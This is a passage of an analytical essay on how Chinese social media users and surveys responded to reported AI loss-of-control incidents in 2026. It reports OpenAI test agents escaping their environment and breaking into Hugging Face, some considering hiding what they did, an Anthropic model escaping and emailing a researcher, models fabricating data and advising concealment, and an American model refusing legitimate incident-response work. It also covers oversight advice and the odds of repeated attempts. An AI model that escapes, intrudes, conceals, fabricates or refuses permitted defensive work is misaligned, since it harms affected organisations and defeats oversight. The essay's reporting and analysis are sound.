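If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. After 30,000 attempts the chance is about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. An agent may improve by reading error messages, which raises its chances, but a defender who notices thousands of failures can shut it out. Because of this risk, Zhou wanted firm limits set in advance on how long an agent runs, how much computing power it has and what it can reach, with an automatic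 cut-off when it does something abnormal.

Zhou concluded that AI had changed the cost of an attack as well as the ability to carry one out. This is consistent with Yuan's complaint that ordinary people couldn't afford a lobster, because the two were making different comparisons. Several hundred yuan a day is expensive for help with emails but cheap for an AI that can hack around the clock.

Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised organisations to use AI to fight AI. Huang said they should monitor everything an agent does at machine speed, restrict its privileges and treat it as a possible traitor. This advice is about using more AI safely, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the companies should stop building such systems. A user could therefore repeat Zhou's or Huang's warning with conviction and still not belong to the alarmed camp.

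Zhou also complained that people could now easily use AI to generate professional-looking technical analyses full of jargon. This makes it harder to find out what users thought of the incident, because a chatbot may have written some of the long, confident explanations on Zhihu, and the people who posted them may have had no particular view.

### A film come true

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, began a public warning about the incident with invented dialogue. In Sinocism's translation, an AI rejects internal testing because "I want to go see the 'outside world,'" then says that the task comes first and that rules are there to be got around. The ministry told readers that these lines were not from a science-fiction film.

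Dismissive users compare warnings to science fiction to play them down, but the ministry used the comparison to argue that something familiar from films had now happened. Yet the imaginary AI is also a film character. The line about the outside world gives it curiosity and a wish to travel, and may also have reminded Chinese readers of the teacher whose resignation letter became famous in 2015 because she wrote that the world was so big and she wanted to see it.

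The second line is much closer to the investigators' findings, because OpenAI's agents were trying to complete their tasks, some of which were impossible.

The ministry also warned that readers' phones and computers might be the next targets. OpenAI's agents had no obvious reason to break into a private phone, because it would not have contained the answers to their test. Most readers' files were probably at greater risk that summer from agents the readers had installed themselves.

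贺's essay also invited the comparison with films, although 贺 argued against it. A still from *The Matrix* appears a few lines below 贺's denial that the escape means AI has awakened. Magazine editors often choose such pictures as decoration, but a reader who only skimmed the article might remember the picture better than the denial.

The evidence for this interpretation therefore comes from officials and editors. Ordinary users have cited *The Matrix* in discussions of AI since at least the 2010s, and some very likely did so in July 2026. A joke about Skynet under one of the hashtags could come from someone who was frightened or someone who thought the whole story was absurd.

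### American carelessness

ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese commentators were quick to present the incident as another case of dangerous American AI getting out of control. They contrasted OpenAI's risky behaviour with Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model. ChinaTalk doesn't assume that Beijing ordered this. Chinese media often give stories a patriotic angle because they know nationalism sells.

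Some of the criticism is fair. OpenAI chose to train highly persistent agents, gave them tasks they could not complete legitimately, and failed to keep them inside the test. But it is harder to see why the fault should be specifically American. Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack, is also American. As Sherman describes it, the refusal that obstructed the defence came from a third American company's safeguards, which were too cautious.

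Blaming carelessness also makes the problem look easier than it may be. If OpenAI was merely sloppy, a more careful company could run the same test safely, which the alarmed camp would doubt. One break-in can't settle that disagreement, but the Chinese experts Huang and Zhou made their recommendations for organisations in China, which suggests they didn't think the problem was limited to American agents.

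Anthropic had already disclosed a similar escape in April, when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had got out of its test environment, reached the internet and emailed one of the company's researchers. A Chinese user who knew about both cases would have had more reason to suspect a pattern among American laboratories. But these laboratories also publish more about their failures than many companies do, and a company that never reports an escape may not be looking for one.

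### Could it have been publicity?

Users who suspect AI companies of advertising danger could make the same charge about what happened in July, but few if any published accounts quote anyone making it before it became prominent in September.

贺 made a more careful version of the argument on 29 July. 贺 wrote that any event people connect with "AI失控" (AI loss of control) spreads panic and gives the power to discuss AI back to those who claim to understand it best, the companies and a few safety experts. This can happen even if the event is real and deeply embarrasses the company, so someone could believe all of OpenAI's report and still resent the authority it gave OpenAI.

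Others besides OpenAI stood to gain. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed American restrictions on them. He told Forlini that open models let the company do its work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the story to argue that American models should have fewer limits.

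Collusion seems unlikely all the same, since Hugging Face had to admit that the agents had reached some of its internal data and credentials.

### How much did GLM-5.2 help?

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries left by the attacker. It had first tried an American model, which refused because, in the company's words, such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

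On 26 July, Xinhua issued a commentary with the word 救场 ("saved the day") in its title, which 新浪网 (Sina) carried. The security think tank 安全内参 (Anquan Neican) went further and concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defence. That doesn't follow, because the American model refused the task and its ability was never tested. GLM-5.2 had the advantage because Hugging Face could download it and it didn't refuse. An American open model without the safeguards that led to the refusal might have worked as well.

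It is also odd to be proud of the missing safeguards, since a model that examines malicious code for a defender will probably examine it for an attacker too. Delangue accepted this but argued that attackers already ignore every safeguard and that defenders need the same abilities. That is reasonable for a company under attack, but it applies to open models in general, not specifically to Chinese ones.

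The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigations closely, saw no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. Even some of the people with the most reason to celebrate were restrained. Zhou said the main lesson for China was that companies in security, finance and health care need models they can run locally and control themselves, not simply that domestic models beat American ones. Xinhua quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, who valued open models mainly because they would make AI technology more diverse.

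Many ordinary users may well have been proud of GLM-5.2, as many had been of DeepSeek the year before. Someone could celebrate the model and still worry that the next group of agents would be harder to stop.

The subject also merged easily with the dispute over open models. 贺's essay begins with a blogger who thought Anthropic hated open models because Kimi K3, a free Chinese model, made Anthropic's trillion-dollar valuation meaningless. 贺 does not identify the blogger, who may well be American. The remark is about money, so someone who shared it in July may not have cared whether AI could escape.

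### The September call to slow down

On 16 September, soon after Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of AI misbehaviour and announced a system for tracking and publishing others, according to am730's *OpenAI再揭6宗AI失控 涉入侵網站、捏造資料、建議隱瞞犯錯方法*.

The closest thing to a documented user reaction comes from comments on the DeepSeek researcher's blog post, in which Irene Zhang found complaints of tired alarmism. The post appeared three days before OpenAI published the six cases, so some commenters probably hadn't heard of them, though all had had nearly two months to hear about Hugging Face.

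Two of the new cases might have interested the Weibo users who had campaigned against AI cheating. In one, a model put invented data on the internet and cited its own document as the source for an answer. In the other, a model suggested how to falsify data and conceal a mistake. OpenAI said that none of the six cases had serious consequences. The two cases connect a complaint that students and teachers already had with the alarmed camp's more abstract worry about deception, but it is unclear whether any users made that connection.

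OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a business conference in San Francisco that the models had become too powerful. He said they could hardly do primary-school arithmetic three summers earlier, but had solved a famous mathematical problem this summer. He also thought the public had changed its view of how likely AI risks are. He may be right, but he was speaking to an American audience, and we can't assume the same is true of Weibo users.

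On 27 September, IT之家's *接连发生AI失控事件，OpenAI再次暂停其最强模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after another model under test gained access to the internet on 20 September. The headline describes the incidents as happening "one after another" (接连) and the pause as happening "again" (再次). Some readers could conclude from such a series that the problem was getting worse, while others might begin to ignore the incidents. The commenters who were already tired of alarmism sound more like the second group.

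A pause is harder to dismiss than a speech because it slows the company down. Determined critics could still call it an excuse for slow progress, the kind Michael Burry had suggested companies would make.

### October to December 2026

The few dated items from the last months of the year suggest that the press kept covering the subject. On 27 November the Shandong newspaper 齐鲁晚报 posted a video, also on 新浪网, whose title asked how far humanity was from AI失控 (loss of control over AI) and put military risks first. Yu Zhuo, head of the metaverse institute at a vocational university in the province, said that people had in effect already handed smart cities and smart roads over to AI. He concluded that loss of control might no longer be confined to a line of error code and could become a real transgression in the physical world.

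Yu's traffic-light example is easier to picture than a break-in at a website for programmers. But a system that times traffic lights has a narrow job and makes no long-term plans. If it failed, people could die, but the cause would most likely be an ordinary fault. Yu was probably right that the stakes are higher in the physical world, but a road system and an agent that alters its own records need different precautions.

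It is unclear how viewers responded to the video, or how users of the three platforms reacted to other AI news in these months.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Each camp could use the incidents as a new example. Alarmed users could point out that agents had attacked a company without being told to and that some had considered hiding what they had done. Sceptics could reply that OpenAI had supplied the goal and Hugging Face had stopped the attack. People who dismiss American warnings could say that American AI had caused the trouble and a free Chinese model had helped clean it up.

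No published study has compared the same users' posts from before and after an incident, which would be necessary to show that it moved anyone from one camp to another. A change in the general mood would not show this, because different people post at different times, as they did in the study of ChatGPT on Weibo.

Some people commenting on Zhihu in September, two months after the break-in, still saw only alarmism. This is a small clue, but their comments do not show what they had thought in June.

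贺 treats Anthropic's blackmail test as part of AI companies' own "dark AI" storytelling, but accepts the Hugging Face incident as proof that models can carry their actions into real systems. So at least one critic of the industry found an attack on a real company more convincing than a laboratory story. The incident did not change the main conclusion of 贺's essay, which is that people should worry about who decides how AI is used.

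An incident can also change a user's opinion without moving them to another camp. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that the alarmed camp is broadly right, and judges that an incident like July's was twice as likely if that camp is right as if it is wrong. The sceptic should now put the chance at about 18%. This is a substantial change, but they would still be a sceptic and might go on writing much the same posts.

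A researcher could look for such changes by taking the Zhihu thread about *AI 2027*, whose answers were written over a year before the break-in, and reading what the same users wrote about AI after July 2026. Some will have written nothing, and those who felt vindicated may have been more eager to return to the subject than those who felt they had been wrong. But if Cui Simo, who called the scenario semi-science fiction, has since written about OpenAI's agents, that answer would be better evidence than hashtags of whether Cui's view had changed.

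## How far do the posts show what Chinese people think?

Posts on Zhihu, Weibo and Bilibili show which arguments about AI danger circulate in China, but they are poor evidence of how many people accept each one. Most people never write about the subject, and researchers see only part of what the rest write. Surveys are better evidence of how common a view is, and recent ones suggest that Chinese internet users are unusually hopeful about AI and that many are also worried.

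### How an opinion gets into a study

A nurse in Chengdu who thinks AI may one day escape human control will appear in a study of posts only if she uses the platform, posts her opinion, gets it past the moderators and attracts enough attention for a search to find it. Her post must also contain one of the researchers' keywords, and their software must interpret it correctly.

Worried and unworried people probably drop out at different rates at each step, so the share of posts that express worry can differ from the share of people who feel it. For example, if 10% of a platform's users are alarmed about AI and write about it five times as often as other users, their posts will make up about 36% of the total.

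The nurse may not use Zhihu, whose users are mostly highly educated, or she may only read it. Mao and Shi-Kupfer report that in 2019 the site had 220 million registered users and more than 130 million answers. Even if each answer had come from a different user, around 40% of users would have written none. The real share must be much higher, because some people write hundreds of answers.

An answer on Zhihu needs votes to be noticed. Mao and Shi-Kupfer kept only three answers per question, so they read only a small part of any long thread. Votes reflect readers' views to some extent, but readers also vote for jokes, famous names and answers that appeared early.

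Search engines' rankings can also affect which posts researchers find. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched without logging in to Zhihu to avoid personalised results, but they could not tell how the engines' algorithms had shaped their sample. When they repeated the search with Sogou, they found threads that Baidu had missed.

Moderators may delete a user's post about AI danger, or the user may not write it because they expect it to be deleted. Nobody outside the platforms can count either kind of missing post. Censors have removed widely read posts about self-driving car crashes. Losing control of AI is not in itself a forbidden subject, since Xi Jinping has publicly warned about it. A user is therefore probably safer writing about OpenAI's agents than about a Chinese car company. If many users make the same calculation, the surviving posts will tie AI danger to American companies more than the people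 who wrote them do in private.

Keyword searches miss some relevant posts. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that by searching for "AI" they missed some discussions of particular uses, such as facial recognition. Searches for "AI ethics" or "ChatGPT" will also miss a nurse who describes her fear of AI in plainer words.

Finally, a program may misread her. Suppose that after the Hugging Face incident she writes, 太棒了，AI终于学会自己加班了，给OpenAI点赞 ("Wonderful, AI has finally learned to work overtime by itself. A thumbs-up for OpenAI"). She means that the company has lost control of its product. A sentiment model that relies on individual words will score the post as positive, because it contains "wonderful" and "thumbs-up" and no negative words. A large language model would probably do better, especially if it were also given the news story she was responding to. But human readers can't always tell sarcasm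 from praise either.

More data won't correct for misread sarcasm, because the mistakes mostly go in one direction. People often mock things with kind words, but less often praise them with harsh ones. If 20 posts in 100 are hostile and half of those are sarcastic, a program that takes sarcasm literally will count only 10 as hostile and the other 10 as positive, and it will make the same proportion of mistakes however many posts it reads. This could be a serious error on Weibo, where Zhang found that satire was one of the main emotions in ordinary users' posts about AI ethics.

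### Why do two studies of WeChat disagree?

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2020), read alone, would suggest that Chinese social media contained hardly any argument about AI. The study covered 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018, taken from WeChat and from People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper. The researchers expected WeChat's authors to challenge the official view, but the two were surprisingly similar. Companies and political actors dominated both, and most articles praised AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

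This is hard to reconcile with posts from the same years by Zhihu users who worried about the future of humanity. Part of the explanation is that many WeChat public accounts belong to organisations with something to promote.

But Mao and Shi-Kupfer also studied WeChat, and in their sample articles focused on risk outnumbered positive ones by almost four to one. Two studies of the same platform reached nearly opposite results, so the platform can't be the whole explanation.

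The search terms probably explain more of the gap. Zeng and colleagues collected articles about AI in general, which would include product launches and investment news. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for ethics and morality, then removed promotions and purely factual news reports. Their search returned 1,173 WeChat posts over six years, less than 1% of the 140,000 articles in the larger study. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the larger study also counts articles from People's Daily Online. Even so, both studies could be right. Researchers could have been discussing their worries in a small share of posts on a platform where most articles about AI celebrated it.

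The studies also measured attitudes differently. Zeng and colleagues used software to compare the numbers of positive and negative words, while Mao and Shi-Kupfer read each article and judged its argument. An article that described ten business opportunities and one serious danger would score as very positive in the word count, but a reader might call it neutral.

Neither study shows what most WeChat users thought. The app had more than 1.2 billion monthly users in China in 2020, and most of those who talked about AI presumably did so in private chats, which the researchers could not search.

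### Comments written to order

Some comments don't express the opinion of the person who posts them. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mention hired "internet commentators", whom Chinese users call the 50 Cent Party (五毛党). More recent operators have used AI to write their comments.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned and thinks probably originated in China. One group appeared to work for a private company whose clients included provincial governments. The other wrote prompts in vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one of its users described running a "water army" (水军), a common term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. This group often asked ChatGPT for a specific number of short comments in a colloquial tone.

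The second group's Chinese-language comments supported China, attacked the United States and Israel, repeated anti-Jewish tropes and harassed Chinese dissidents. The comments about AI that OpenAI describes were aimed mainly at foreign readers. They blamed data centres for Americans' electricity bills or accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The posts that OpenAI traced were on X, where most got little or no response. The company reports no such posts on Zhihu, Weibo or Bilibili, and none about AI escaping human control.

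OpenAI might not know about such comments, because it can see only what people ask its own models to write, and it says China's strategy for such operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI also had reason to defend its reputation, because a connected network of accounts had spread claims about stolen ChatGPT data that the company calls entirely false.

The report shows that operators can cheaply produce large batches of Chinese comments that sound casual, but it is not evidence that anyone has done this in threads about AI risk. If somebody did, the easiest message to spread would be that American AI companies are reckless or hypocritical. Many real users think so too, so the wording of a single comment would seldom show that it was fake. The account's history would be more useful, because a Zhihu author who has argued about AI for years is less likely to be fake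 than a new account that posts one line under a hashtag.

### What do surveys find?

Surveys can include people who never post. The most useful recent one is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a study of attitudes to military AI that also asked about AI in general. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adult internet users in China and 1,000 in each of eight other places between 28 January and 2 March 2026. It drew them from a panel it had already recruited, with quotas for age, gender and region.

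Respondents rated four statements about benefits and four about risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two of the risk statements are close to the subject of the online debate:

- "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives."
- "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity."

The other two risk statements were about unemployment and about political parties manipulating voters. These are the average scores for China and four of the other places:

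| Place | Benefits of AI | Risks of AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 |

China had the highest benefit score of the nine places and the lowest risk score. But its risk score of 4.56 was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average Chinese respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that AI was risky.

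The risk score is an imperfect measure of fear of losing control because it averages responses to all four statements. The statement about voters is an odd one to put to people in a one-party state, and their responses to it may have lowered China's average or added noise.

The wording of the other statements also matters. Losing control "over our lives" describes 观潮's manager, who signs whatever list the system produces, better than it describes an agent that escapes from a test. The statement about existential threats concerns "unchecked" development, so people who trust the government to check AI could agree with it and still feel safe. The panel also under-represents people who seldom use the internet, and our nurse might never have joined it.

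An older survey, the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, asked about AI risk in more detail. It collected 1,028 valid responses from students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, about a year after the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The researchers recruited students through "Treehole" (树洞), an online platform that each university runs for its own members. These students are better placed than most people to influence Chinese AI, but they are a tiny and unusual part of the public.

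According to the surveyors' summary, 80% agreed that AI does more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. But a longer version of the *Survey* reports that 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, while about 6% disagreed. Some students may have given the answer they thought was safest. They had to supply their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and a reader of the *Survey* wondered whether this had affected their answers. One of the surveyors replied that the students had seemed amused by the survey and not at all worried about filling it in.

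A third survey asked directly whether AI will destroy humanity, but it is too small to be conclusive. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 60 people from China with 52 from Germany, all recruited through personal networks. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about the next ten years, so each statement got only about a dozen Chinese ratings.

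The Chinese participants rated the likelihood that AI "destroys humanity" at -19 on average, and the Germans rated it at -54, on a scale from -100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). Individual ratings varied so widely that a gap of this size between two groups of a dozen people could easily be due to chance. The Chinese participants also rated the value of an AI that destroys humanity at about -5, almost neutral, so some of them may have misunderstood the question or not taken it seriously.

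### Can people be hopeful about AI and still fear losing control?

People can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it might end in catastrophe, and a simple question about benefits and harms won't detect this. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe, and expects AI to improve life otherwise, could honestly tell a pollster that AI will do more good than harm.

Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* that polls have misled foreign observers about Chinese enthusiasm for AI. She cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation that draws on several large surveys, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45% of Americans thought AI more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI's output at work, compared with 52% of Americans. Qian objects that people may give such answers either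 because they are excited about AI or because they think they must not miss out on it.

Qian traces the second attitude to the 1990s, when Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 24 million workers while other people, mostly on the south-eastern coast, were getting rich. Many people concluded that nobody could stop such a change and that individuals could only join it before it was too late. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. Qian thinks the same mentality led crowds to install OpenClaw despite official warnings.

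Qian also mentions that 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% thought it would replace jobs. If both figures come from the same people, at least 44% must have held both opinions, because the two percentages add up to 144%. By the same arithmetic, at least 65% of the students both thought AI does more good than harm and wanted the government to regulate it.

Her explanation is plausible, but these polls don't test it. Many people who argue about AI on Zhihu and Bilibili are too young to remember the layoffs, though they may have learned the lesson from their parents. Fear of missing the bus is also a fear about work and status. It helps explain why someone who expects to lose a job to AI might still welcome it, but it is little evidence of whether that person expects AI to escape human control.

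Wanting regulation is only indirect evidence of that fear, since a student might want rules against fraud or deepfakes. Answers also depend on the remedy offered. In an earlier Chinese poll that the student researchers cite, a pollster who had asked only about a pause might have concluded that hardly anyone was worried. Only 5.65% of respondents supported a six-month pause in all research on large AI models, though others chose a narrower pause, while 90.81% supported requiring an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

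Jungherr and colleagues avoided part of the problem by measuring benefits and risks separately, so that respondents could agree with both. China's averages were above the midpoint on both scales, which suggests that many people agreed with both, although averages can't show how many. Across the nine places, people who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more likely to support its military use. The researchers had expected the reverse. One explanation they suggest is that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. A Weibo user could likewise fear what AI may become and still want China to build it first.

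Brauner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sindermann and others that compared fear and acceptance of AI in a German and a Chinese sample. The Chinese respondents accepted AI more readily, but the study did not find that they feared it less.
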